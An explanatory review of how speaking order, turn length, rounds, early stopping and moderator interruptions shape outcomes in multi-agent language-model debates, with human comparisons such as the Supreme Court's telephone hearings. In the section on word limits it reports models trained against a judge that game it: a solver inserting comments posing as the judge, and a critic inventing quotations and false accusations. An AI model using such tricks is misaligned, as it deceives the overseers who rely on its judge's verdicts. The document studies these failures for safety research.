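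Adding agreeable weak models gave the strong model still more influence, but the team's accuracy fell from 68.08% to 67.23%. To see how this can happen, suppose the two sides disagree on 100 questions. The strong model is right on 50, the weak models are right on 25, and both sides are wrong on the other 25. The team would get 50 answers right if the strong model won every disagreement, and 75 if each side won exactly when it was right. Extra influence for the strong model therefore helps only on the 50 questions it has right, and it does harm on the 25 the weak models have right. A disagreeable strong model can still yield to good evidence, but weak models told to compromise may give way whether or not they are right.

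Xu and colleagues conclude that the strong model needs enough resistance to hold its position when it speaks last, but not so much influence that it dominates the others. In their own results, however, the team was most accurate when the strong model spoke first and no model had a personality, which was also when the strong model had by far the most influence, so influence alone can't have been the problem. It seems more likely that the instruction to compromise made the weak models worse at defending correct answers, although the difference between the two versions is less than a point and could be partly chance.

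A second set of personality instructions was based on extraversion. Whichever side received one lost three to four points of influence, whether it was told to be confident or reserved. Any personality instruction may therefore weaken a model slightly, perhaps because it distracts the model from the question. If so, the specific effect of disagreeableness is larger than the 9.55 points in the table.

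How well the repair works may also depend on its wording. For one team, GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers replaced the detailed instructions with a simple request to assume high or low agreeableness. A disagreeable strong model again had more influence than an agreeable one, at 82.71% against 78.56%. But the team's accuracy no longer improved. It was 74.17%, compared with an average of 74.43% when the models were given no personality.

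To use the repair, a moderator has to know which model is stronger. Making the weak models disagreeable by mistake would lower accuracy by 2.42 points, more than making the strong one disagreeable raises it. A moderator who knows which model is stronger could instead let it speak first, which raised accuracy more than the repair did and needed no special instructions. The repair makes most sense when something else determines the speaking order, for instance when cheap models write first drafts that an expensive one reviews.

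### Last on the page, first in the conversation

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, they report that the viewpoints placed last have the most influence. In their experiments, ten copies of a model first answered a question independently. Each copy then received the others' answers in a list and wrote an updated answer. The researchers changed only the order of the list.

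Putting the correct answers at the end raised accuracy, sometimes greatly. On a test of logical deduction, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, went from 41.2% to 64.0%, and GPT-4o mini went from 87.2% to 90.4%. A larger reasoning model stayed at 99.6%. The improvements on a set of 500 mathematics problems were smaller, between zero and 6.6 points. Shuffling the list at random was not significantly different from keeping it fixed, as one would expect if accuracy depends on whether the correct answers are near the end.

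The last answers in the list also have more influence when they are wrong. For a few questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers and added them to the list in different orders. When all 40 answers for one side came first, about 20 answers for the other side were enough to shift the results by 50%. With all 80 answers in the list, the outcome still depended on which group came last.

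A moderator can't normally put the correct answers last, because nobody knows yet which ones they are. Zhang and colleagues tried placing the most common answer last instead. On logical deduction and a test about geometric shapes, this raised accuracy by less than four points for most models and by 9.6 at best. This order strengthens the majority, so it would not have helped in the debate about the key, where the majority was wrong.

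The two findings are compatible because "order" means something different in each. Zhang and colleagues rearranged existing texts, so the order changed only how much weight a reader gave each answer. In a sequential debate, the order also affects what later speakers write. Xu and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, pointing out that a new speaking order produces a new conversation.

A preference for the latest message can give the first speaker an advantage. In an invented example, three models speak in turn, and each copies the last message it has read with probability 60% and otherwise gives its own answer. One strong model prefers B and two weak ones prefer H. If the strong model speaks first, the second speaker has read only that message and switches to B 60% of the time, which gives B a majority whatever the third speaker says. If the second speaker stays with H, the third does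 too, and H wins. The strong model's answer therefore wins the first round 60% of the time. If the strong model speaks last, both weak models have already said H, so B cannot win the round.

The distinction matters for moderators who control both the speaking order and the list of messages each agent receives. They could let a model speak early and still place its message last in the other agents' lists. The two effects might then add up, but neither experiment tested this.

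### How long the first word lasts

In the teams that Xu and colleagues tested, the first speaker still had an advantage after four rounds of debate. That advantage seemed to fade in a longer debate on political questions. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues had three agents play a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated affiliation. The agents debated abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration, with opening statements, ten rounds of argument and closing statements. Another model, Mistral 7B, then scored each statement from 1 to 7 for how strongly its speaker would agree with a given position.

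Bandaru and colleagues tried all six speaking orders. The order significantly affected average attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence, but they do not report a significant effect for immigration. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three agents tended to lean further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes were similar regardless of who had started. The researchers still had the unaffiliated agent speak first in their later experiments, so that neither party's agent would set the direction of the debate.

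In these debates, the Republican agents generally drifted towards the Democrat's position, while the other two stayed near where they had begun. The researchers attribute this to a political leaning in the models. A strong enough leaning would bring the debates to a similar end from any start, even if the agents weighed the arguments no better, so the results don't show that ten rounds of argument corrected the bias.

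Announcing that the debate was closing also affected the agents' attitudes. The researchers compared debates that ended with an announced closing statement with debates that ended with an ordinary round. With the announcement, the unaffiliated agents went 43% of the way back from their average mid-debate attitude to their opening one, compared with 31% without it. The Republican agents instead moved sharply away from their opening position. So the attitudes in the closing statements partly reflect how the moderator asked for them, and an ordinary final round might have shown a somewhat different gap.

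Another difference is that the political agents had assigned identities to return to and no need to agree. An early lead is probably harder to reverse when it removes an alternative from the discussion, as in the debate about the key, than when it only shifts the tone. The political debates also produced no group decision, so they don't show whether the first speaker would have won a vote. If a moderator had stopped the debates after two or three rounds, the first speaker's influence would still have been visible.

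### Judges who only read the debate

A judge who reads a finished debate is in a similar position to the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, because nothing the judge thinks can change what the debaters have said. One might therefore expect language models in this role to favour the side that spoke last. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 systematically did so. That model is now very old, but the result agrees with the earlier work that led Carro and colleagues to choose simultaneous turns.

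Human judges may lean the other way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates between language models about short detective stories with a known solution. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. The sides took turns, speaking three times each. They first laid out facts that suited them, then made their accusation, and finally replied to the other side. Each participant read one debate but not the original story, and earned a bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

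The experiment mainly tested rhetorical tricks. Liu and colleagues wrote four plain debates and 64 versions in which one side used a technique meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment, such as jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. They applied each technique sometimes to the correct side and sometimes to the incorrect side. Overall, the techniques moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This probably overstates the effect of average rhetoric, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it won over at least one of six language models and pushed none of them the other way.

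The difference associated with speaking order was larger. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the four plain debates, the figures were 75% (of only 32 judges) and 32% (of only 40). Judges also chose the side using a rhetorical technique more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%).

One plausible reason for such an effect is that the judges knew nothing about the case, so the first speaker chose which facts they learned first. The second speaker had the last word, but by then the judges already had one account in mind. In D'Agostino and Seidmann's model of trials, neither side ever prefers to go first, but the judge in that model draws the right conclusions from everything a side leaves out, which ordinary readers may not do.

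The experiment's design, however, makes it hard to separate the effect of order from the effect of the stories. Liu and colleagues say that they balanced the speaking order, and they did so across the whole experiment, with the side accusing the real culprit speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. But the order never changed within a story, so comparing debates in which that side spoke first with those in which it spoke second also means comparing two stories with the other two. The table shows the results for the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The last column is derived from the one before it.

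| Story | First speaker accused | Judges who were right | Judges who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | The culprit | 72% | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | The culprit | 66% | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | An innocent suspect | 29% | 71% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | An innocent suspect | 51% | 49% |

Judges may prefer the first speaker, or those two debates may have been easier to judge correctly. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest of the four stories were the two in which the true side spoke first. The researchers report a probability below one in a thousand that a difference this large would arise by chance, but their calculation treats the 369 judgments as independent even though they concern only four stories.

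The stories come from a website whose readers vote on which suspects are guilty, and these votes help to test the second explanation. Of the guilty votes for the two suspects in each debate, the culprit received 84% in the quarterback story, 53% in the necklace story, 58% in the briefcase story and 86% in the trophy story. The average is 68% for the first two stories, in which the true side spoke first, and 72% for the other two, so readers of the full stories did not find the first pair easier. This evidence is only indirect, because the judges in the experiment read debates about the stories, and a model may have argued one side of a debate better than the other.

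The six language models that Liu and colleagues used for screening read the same debates. On the four plain ones, they gave five correct verdicts out of 12 when the true side spoke first and eight out of 12 when it spoke second, the reverse of the human pattern. The two debates in which the true side spoke second may have been easier, which would make the human result more striking. Or the models may have favoured the second speaker, as GPT-3.5 did, in which case their verdicts are weak evidence of difficulty. With only 24 verdicts, the difference could also be due to chance.

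Neither set of figures supports the idea that easy stories produced the human result. Judges clearly favoured the first speaker in three out of four stories, and about 61% of the 369 judges sided with whoever spoke first. A first-speaker advantage among human judges is therefore more likely than not, but the 22-point gap between the two orders is a poor guide to its size. To measure it, researchers would have to run the same stories in both orders and use enough stories that one unusually hard case could not move the average.

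## What do longer turns and more rounds change?

A side that gets longer turns probably wins somewhat more often, and rounds after the first exchange change few verdicts. Later rounds matter more when one side bluffs and the judge can't check its claims without help, or when a lone dissenter needs time to persuade a majority.

### Longer turns

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues included 16 debates in which one side got two extra sentences in both its accusation and its final reply. In a plain debate, each side had three sentences for its accusation and five for its final reply. Judgments moved 11.1 percentage points towards the side with the extra sentences, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 22.3. Because the interval includes zero, the result alone does not establish that length helps. The researchers planned only five judges for each of these debates, about 80 in total,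 so the estimate was bound to be rough.

The extra sentences gave a second reason to believe the side's claim and explained why it mattered. In the story about a stolen necklace, the basic case against the culprit was that her pointed heels could have marked the bedroom carpet. The longer turn added that she carried a purse in which she could have hidden the necklace. Judges who moved towards the side with longer turns may therefore have responded sensibly to more evidence. To isolate the effect of length, an experiment would have to present the same facts in more words.

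If a moderator gives one side a longer turn without telling the judge, that side can gain an advantage even when the judge is sensible and has no preference for long texts. The listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's model knows how many arguments each debater may present and sets the standard of proof accordingly, but the judges of the detective stories had no grounds to suspect that one side had been allowed more reasons than the other.

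### Word limits in debate training

Length becomes a bigger problem when models train against a judge, because training rewards whatever wins votes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both a solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argued against the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. This setup was meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to fool the judge instead of solving the problem.

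In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long texts. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and left the solutions unlimited. The prompt told the critic to stay within the limit, and training deducted a penalty in proportion to any excess:

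critic's reward = (1 − *r*) − λ × max(0, words − limit)

The critic can exceed the word limit, but each extra word carries a penalty of λ. Suppose λ is 0.01 (an invented figure). Each of the eight votes is worth 0.125, so winning one more vote would outweigh the 0.10 penalty for ten extra words but not the 0.13 penalty for thirteen. The limit doesn't count the critic's private reasoning, which neither the judge nor the solver can read.

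With these limits in place, debate worked better than having the judge read only the solution. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key set the rewards. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas without a critic it declined as the solver learned tricks such as inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge.

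Changing the word limit made little difference to the solver's accuracy, even though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game. The researchers trained only one model at each limit, so they could have missed small differences. They also tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so it is unclear at what length the critic begins to overwhelm this judge.

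These rules deliberately let the solver write as much as it likes while limiting the critic's length. They made the judge harder to fool, though a moderator concerned only with equal time would have rejected them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic who finds a subtle error may need more than 150 words to explain it to a weaker judge.

### Who gains from a short clock

Short turns favour the side that can make its point quickly, and a false claim is often quicker to make than to disprove. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and restricting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff, regularly inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. Such an accusation fits easily into fifty words. The opponent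 can answer just as briefly by pointing to the one step that fails, as Irving and colleagues intended, but only if it has a turn to answer and the judge can check that step.

When time is short, being the only speaker is an advantage. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, if only one debater speaks and has time for just two arguments, every error under the best judging rule favours that debater. In Bandaru and colleagues' political debates, the first speaker's early lead faded only in the later rounds, so a short debate may also preserve that lead.

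### What a rebuttal adds

To counter the bluffing, Kenton and colleagues gave the solver another turn to answer the critique. The weakened judge then became more reliable, and the solver reached almost the same accuracy as it had with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The solver's rebuttals relied on capital letters, bold type and accusations against the critic, but the judge still seemed to focus on the mathematics again. In early experiments, the extra turn brought no benefit with the normal judge, because that judge was already performing well.

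Rebuttals made no measurable difference in a study of models that had no debate training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles. A proposer gave an answer and a critic declared whether it agreed. They then exchanged two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In a second version, the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening position.

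The researchers compared both versions with a form of consultancy in which the judge asked no questions. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. They also read the judges' written verdicts to see how often a judge had worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Gain from full debate over consultancy | Judge checked the answer: openings only | Judge checked the answer: full debate |
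|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 25% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, and for all three, the opening statements alone worked as well as the full exchange. The judge reached the same verdict either way in 94–99% of cases. The size of the benefit from a critic is less certain, because the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

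The last two pairs gained nothing from either version. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's argument without checking it. Full debate roughly doubled how often these judges checked, but their scores still did not improve, so more rounds apparently do not always help a weak judge, even when it checks more often.

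Rebuttals may have helped in one study and not in the other because the critics behaved differently. Kenton and colleagues trained their critic by rewarding it for winning, so it learned to attack correct solutions, and the solver needed a chance to expose the false attacks. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree with the proposer. When these critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong answers, and a proposer has no reason to rebut a critic who agrees with it. The debaters also had to keep their positions to the end, so they could not announce a change of mind in a later speech. If this explanation is right, a moderator can save money by ending after one critique when the critic has no incentive to win, but should allow a reply when the critic has that incentive.

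An older experiment had already raised doubts about how much rebuttal contributes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), models argued over questions about short stories that the judge could read only in quotations. The judge was right 68% of the time when it read one side, and 72% when it judged each side separately and the researchers averaged the results. Accuracy rose to 75% when it read both sides together, even though neither side had seen the other's arguments. Accuracy was 77% in a debate where each side could answer the other.

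Most of the improvement therefore came from hearing both sides. Even the last two points may not be due to rebuttal, because the debaters were trained to debate, while the models in the other conditions were trained to persuade a judge unopposed. Judges were as accurate after debates with one turn per side, which leave no room for rebuttal, as after debates with two. However, the debaters were small models with eight billion parameters, and Arnesen and colleagues could not rule out that these models were bad at refuting each other. Elasky and colleagues found a similar result with much stronger models, which makes it less likely that weak debaters fully explain the finding.

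### How far positions move

In discussions without a judge, extra rounds can help only if the participants are willing to change their minds. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied groups of two or three recent models discussing 50 opinion questions on political and social issues. Each model chose an answer alone and then took part in a chain of four or five replies. In 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, its last answer matched its first. The three-member debates were longer and exposed each model to more opponents, but they produced no more change than the two-member debates.

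Without any instruction on tone, these models strongly agreed with 65–92% of the messages they answered, so many of them had little to argue about. Models that start out agreeing are likely to keep their positions, so the turns after a challenge are more informative. Qian's counts for two-member debates imply that models changed their answer in a little over a fifth of those turns when both came from the same developer, and in about 12% when they came from different developers.

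Manufactured disagreement had almost no effect on how often models changed their answers. In one experiment, Qian secretly told a model to oppose whatever its partner had just said. The share of the partners' replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, yet the partners changed their answer in only 7.7% of cases, against 6.4% in the ordinary debates. A moderator who judged the discussion by how much the models argued would greatly overestimate how often they changed their answers.

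Part of the reason may be that models stick to an answer once they have given it. Qian measured how much probability two of the models assigned to their chosen option. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average was 45.9% when the model saw only the question and 93.0% after it had stated its choice and the discussion had begun, and it barely changed after that. Asking every participant to commit to an answer before the discussion may therefore keep a minority from being swayed by earlier speakers, but also make later rounds less useful.

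None of the 50 questions had a correct answer, so these results can't show whether the models should have changed their positions. The results also differ from those of the factual debates run by Xu and colleagues, in which a strong model that spoke last often gave up its answer and deferred to two weaker models. In those debates, the strong model read the weaker models' statements before making any of its own.

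People who judge a debate from outside seem to change their minds more easily. Carro and colleagues asked their judges for a verdict before the debate and again after each side had three turns. The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% partly because the researchers made sure about half of the judges held a false belief about the general topic.

Some weaker AI models became more accurate after reading the same kind of debate, and others became less accurate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. For most of the other models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. More argument therefore does not reliably help a weak judge, and can lead it to abandon a correct answer. The researchers did not ask for verdicts between turns, so the improvement among humans may have come from the first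 turn or the last.

Some of the human judges then discussed the debate with one another for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, and the discussion did not raise it further (62.2%).

### Stopping at the first agreement

Later rounds often add little, so several recent systems try to end each debate as soon as further rounds would no longer help. Stopping every debate after the same early round is hard to improve on. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), agents read the answers of a few randomly chosen peers in each round, and accuracy was close to its peak from round two to round five. Stopping after round three was about as accurate as running the debate longer or using rules that based the stopping point on the agents' answers, and it used the fewest tokens.

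Other systems end the debate based on how far the agents agree. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a model rates after each round how closely the agents' positions match, and the debate ends when a statistical test on these ratings reaches a threshold. The paper presents this as a way to control how much computing a debate uses and states that it does not improve an answer by itself. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two different models debate until they agree. If they keep swapping answers, each adopting the other's last position, the system ends the debate and passes the question to a further stage.

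Majority agreement is a poor signal to end a debate if one participant has a good reason to disagree but has not yet had time to persuade the others. In the debate about the shaft key, the strong model needed a second round to win over the two weak copies when it was instructed to resist. An orchestrator that stopped at a majority would have ended the debate after the first round with the wrong answer. Waiting for unanimity would have added one round and produced the correct answer.

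The invented three-agent team from the theory of herding shows what is at stake. If its two weak agents, each right 60% of the time, speak before the strong one, a group that hears everyone and weighs the statements by accuracy is right 80% of the time. Now suppose that the orchestrator stops as soon as two agents agree. The weak agents agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on the wrong one 16% of the time, and the strong agent speaks only in the remaining 48%:

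0.36 + 0.48 × 0.80 = 0.744

Early stopping saves about half a turn per question and lowers accuracy by 5.6 points. The strong agent, which speaks last, would have corrected the group in 12.8% of cases and misled it in 7.2%. If the last speaker were a third weak agent, it could never outweigh two that agreed, and stopping early would not lower accuracy. Early stopping is harmless when the remaining speakers are no stronger than those that have already spoken, but an orchestrator can seldom verify this.

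A better rule would take into account how trustworthy the particular agreement is. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) proposes one. After each round, the system looks up the most similar moments in earlier debates whose correct answers are known and uses them to estimate a lower bound on the chance that the current answer is right. If that bound is at least 1 − α, where α is a chosen tolerance for error, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and if no answer has met the threshold by the end of the last round, a person decides. Under the paper's assumptions, this keeps the probability of accepting a wrong answer below a limit set in advance. The rule protects dissenters indirectly. If similar earlier debates usually reached the right answer, the system will still cut off the rare dissenter who is right.

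Choosing the final answer matters as much as deciding when to stop. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to do both. With Llama 3.1 8B as the debater, the complete system averaged 57.3% over five tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The average was 52.3% when the trained moderator only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, and 51.9% when it only chose the answer after a fixed three rounds. Better timing alone therefore helped little, at least with this small, now old model.

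Requiring unanimity has its own risks, because it puts pressure on judges who disagree. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate for three rounds. Judges in the minority changed their verdict 25.1% of the time when they were free to differ and 53.8% of the time when the panel had to reach a consensus. Forced consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly in panels where most judges had started with a true belief. Voting without discussion gave better results.

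These panels had a fixed number of rounds, and none of the studies of adaptive stopping reports results for dissenters separately, so we can only infer how stopping at the first agreement affects a dissenter who is right. A moderator who wants to save rounds by stopping early could at least record each agent's answer before the discussion. If the agreed answer contradicts the one the most accurate agent gave alone, another round is probably worth running.

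### Speaking time in televised debates

In debates among human politicians, candidates who are ahead in the polls often get more speaking time. In the Democratic primary debate in Miami on 27 June 2019, Joe Biden, who led the polls, spoke for more than 13 minutes, while Andrew Yang, who was far behind, spoke for about three.

This correlation is weak evidence that speaking time wins support. Moderators put more questions to leading candidates, rivals attack them more often, and the rules often let attacked candidates reply. Popular candidates would therefore speak longer even if the extra time persuaded nobody. Biden spoke longest in Miami, where Kamala Harris attacked his record on school busing, but he lost ground in the polls that followed. Measuring the effect of speaking time would require allotting it at random, which is impractical with presidential candidates but easy with language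 models.

In *Democratizing the Debates* (2015), the Annenberg Working Group on Presidential Campaign Debate Reform proposed a chess clock for general-election debates, so that the moderator would no longer allocate time. Each candidate would have a total of 45 minutes, and the clock would run whenever that candidate spoke. No contribution could last longer than three minutes, and a candidate who had used up the 45 minutes could not speak again. Running long would then use up the candidate's own time, whereas under ordinary rules it often takes time from the opponent. Equal minutes would still not guarantee equal opportunity, because a candidate who faced more accusations would have to use more of their time to respond to them.

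The equivalent for AI debaters would be one word limit for the whole debate instead of a limit on each turn. A debater could then open briefly and save words for a rebuttal in case its opponent bluffed. A critic could use most of its words to explain one subtle error, which the fixed limits used by Kenton and colleagues prevent. But it could also use them to overwhelm a judge that prefers long texts, so the total would have to be small enough to rule that out.

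## What happens when a moderator interrupts, silences or picks the next speaker?

A moderator who decides when each turn ends can give one side far more time, even if everyone gets the same number of turns. Among AI agents, interruptions can greatly reduce how much text is produced, and silencing one agent makes the group's answers more alike. There is little evidence that either leads to better conclusions. Choosing each speaker to suit the state of the discussion has so far worked only slightly better than a fixed rotation.

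### The Supreme Court by telephone

The closest human evidence comes from the US Supreme Court, which heard ten arguments by telephone in May 2020 because of the pandemic. In the courtroom, any of the nine justices can interrupt an advocate at almost any moment, and Chief Justice John Roberts had seldom done more than keep time. On the telephone, nobody could see who wanted to speak, so Roberts controlled the turns. Each advocate spoke for two minutes without interruption. Roberts then asked the first questions and called on the other justices in order of seniority. He decided when each justice's turn ended, unless the justice finished early, and the Court had not promised turns of equal length.

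Jacobi, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Oral Argument in the Time of COVID*, compared these hearings with 113 that the same justices held in person between October 2018 and March 2020. They timed each justice's whole exchange with an advocate, including the answers, because counting only the justice's own words can mislead. In a hearing about President Trump's financial records, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg began with a question of 159 words, while Justice Samuel Alito spoke twice, using 96 words in total. Roberts cut off the advocate's answer to Ginsburg after 174 words and moved on. Alito received 338 words of answers, which made his exchange 30% longer than hers.

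In the telephone hearings, the justices other than Roberts each averaged between 2.6 and 2.9 exchanges per hearing, but the length of their exchanges differed much more. Telephone hearings lasted 85 minutes on average, compared with 61 for in-person hearings that term, and most of the extra time went to the five conservative justices.

| Average change per justice and hearing | Conservative justices | Liberal justices |
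|---|---|---|
| Minutes of exchange with advocates | +3.60 | +0.61 |
| Words in these exchanges | +454 | −26 |
| Speaking turns in these exchanges | −1.75 | −11.78 |
| Questions asked | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Comments made | +8.2 | −4.3 |

Roberts interrupted another justice eleven times. The justice was a liberal every time and a woman nine times. In a hearing about employers who object to covering contraception, Alito had questioned one advocate for four and a half minutes when he asked to put "one other question". Roberts let him continue for almost thirteen more minutes. Roberts cut Justice Sonia Sotomayor off mid-sentence after she had questioned the same advocate for four and a half minutes, and she later got another 32 seconds.

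Roberts also decided how to use leftover time. In the hearing about Trump's records, he opened an extra round with his own questions and got 597 words of answers. When Sotomayor's turn came, she asked one question, and Roberts cut off her follow-up after five words.

### Was it the format or the Chief Justice?

Jacobi and colleagues conclude that Roberts, knowingly or not, used his new power to help his ideological allies. The time figures alone can't establish this, because a neutral timekeeper would also have produced some of the shift. Justice Clarence Thomas, a conservative, had not spoken at all in that term's in-person hearings, but his exchanges took almost eight minutes per telephone hearing. Any procedure that called on everyone would probably have increased his time. The five conservatives gained 18 minutes between them, so the four besides Thomas gained about 2.5 minutes each,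 still four times as much as the liberals gained.

Much of Alito's share comes from the contraception hearing, in which his exchanges took 22 minutes. Without that hearing, and excluding Roberts's procedural remarks, Alito's share is slightly smaller than Sotomayor's. The conservatives took more time than the liberals in all ten hearings, but they made up five of the nine justices, so equal time for each justice would have given them 56%.

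The liberals had also spoken more in person, as the outnumbered side on the Court usually does. A procedure that gives everyone a similar turn will therefore reduce their lead no matter who runs it. Jacobi and colleagues reply that justices choose how much to speak in person and that it is unclear why a format should even this out. That is a reasonable objection to the format, but it doesn't show that Roberts applied it unfairly. The evidence also comes from only ten hearings, and the cases were unusual because the Court had chosen urgent and politically charged disputes to hear by telephone.

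The interruptions are better evidence about Roberts himself. All eleven were of liberals, who made up half of the eight justices he could interrupt. If each interruption had been equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of this would be one in 2,048. But the interruptions were not independent. At least six of the article's examples are of Sotomayor, several just as she began a follow-up, and a justice who keeps adding follow-ups gives the timekeeper more occasions to stop her. This can't fully explain the pattern, because Alito also kept adding follow-ups and Roberts let him.

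The evidence on whether Roberts treated women differently is less clear. Three of the four liberals were women, so if he had interrupted liberals regardless of sex, about eight of the eleven interruptions would have been of women, close to the actual nine. The researchers report that he also cut into women's exchanges with advocates significantly more often than men's, but every woman on the Court at the time was a liberal, so the comparison can't fully separate sex from ideology. They attribute most of the shift in speaking time to ideology.

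The study shows that an equal number of turns offers little protection if the moderator can end each turn at will. A published time limit for each justice, enforced by something like the chess clock proposed for presidential debates, would have removed most of that discretion. The study measured speaking time and interruptions, so it can't show whether another timekeeper would have changed any ruling.

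The format also made it harder for justices to respond to an advocate's points as they came up, and a clock would not have fixed this. Justices and advocates took 2.6 turns a minute by telephone, compared with 3.9 in person. A justice whose turn had passed could no longer challenge what an advocate went on to say, and one still waiting could often respond only after the discussion had moved on.

### Listeners that interrupt

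*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) presents a way for one AI agent to interrupt another in the middle of a message. The speaker sends its message in chunks of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). After each chunk, the listener reads the message so far and answers yes or no on whether to interrupt. If it answers yes, the speaker stops at once and the listener replies to the unfinished message. Otherwise, the speaker sends the next chunk.

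These checks add few tokens. For a 256-token message, the listener gives at most sixteen one-token answers, which together are as long as a single chunk, so an interruption that saves at least one chunk offsets them. The totals count only the tokens that agents write, including these answers, and leave out the tokens they read, which take less compute.

In this system the listener can interrupt, and the listener is not always a moderator. In a guessing game, the guesser interrupts the agent describing a secret word. In a scheduling task, a traveller interrupts two agents helping to plan meetings. The third task is a debate in which one agent defends a correct answer to an exam question and another defends a wrong one. The listener in this task is the moderator, who asks clarifying questions, can stop either debater once confident of the answer, and picks the winner.

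Models that had only been told they could interrupt did so too early. In the scheduling task, the listener broke in after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had almost four chunks. It missed information and had to ask for it again, so the average conversation grew from 11.5 messages to 15. In the guessing game, a small listener's success rate fell from 74% to 50%, and the agents wrote a third more text. When asked to rate its understanding after each chunk, GPT-4o usually called it good or full even when its guess was wrong.

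The researchers then trained listeners to time their interruptions better. For each point at which a listener could break in, they simulated how the conversation might continue and compared the results with those from hearing the full message. They labelled an interruption as good if

Δcost < 0 and Δperformance ≥ 0

where cost is the total number of tokens that all agents write until the end of the conversation, and performance is success at the task. An interruption that shortens the current message but leads to more messages later can therefore still count as bad. Finally, they fine-tuned the listeners to predict these labels.

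Across the three tasks, trained interruption reduced the amount of text by 32.2% compared with full messages. Success rates stayed the same or rose by up to 6.3 percentage points. The table shows results for the debate task, with two sizes of Llama 3.1 as the moderator.

| | Full turns | Debaters told to be concise | Untrained interruption | Trained interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small moderator (8B): correct verdicts | 52.0% | 52.3% | 53.7% | 58.3% |
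| Tokens per debate | 1,531 | 829 | 1,690 | 782 |
| Large moderator (70B): correct verdicts | 64.7% | 65.7% | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| Tokens per debate | 1,617 | 847 | 1,707 | 806 |

Trained interruption halved the length of the debates, but telling the debaters to be concise shortened them almost as much. Interruption saved only another 5% or so beyond that. The small moderator chose between two sides, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and it barely beat that until it learned to interrupt. Its accuracy then rose to 58.3%, with a reported margin of eight points either way, so the improvement may be partly luck. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at detecting when they have enough information to decide.

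The training rewards short conversations and correct verdicts, but it doesn't discourage a moderator from cutting off one side of a debate more often than the other. Because the same model also picks the winner, its provisional verdict determines how much it hears from each side. A moderator that becomes confident too soon may cut off an argument that would have changed its verdict. Roberts's colleagues could at least complain to him, whereas a debater that the protocol has stopped can't object until its next turn.

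Letting every agent interrupt brought smaller savings. When all three agents in the scheduling task could interrupt one another, the average round shrank from 103 to 64 tokens, but the number of rounds rose from about 13 to 20. The researchers had trained these agents only for conversations with a single interrupter, so further training might help.

### Silencing the lowest-ranked speaker

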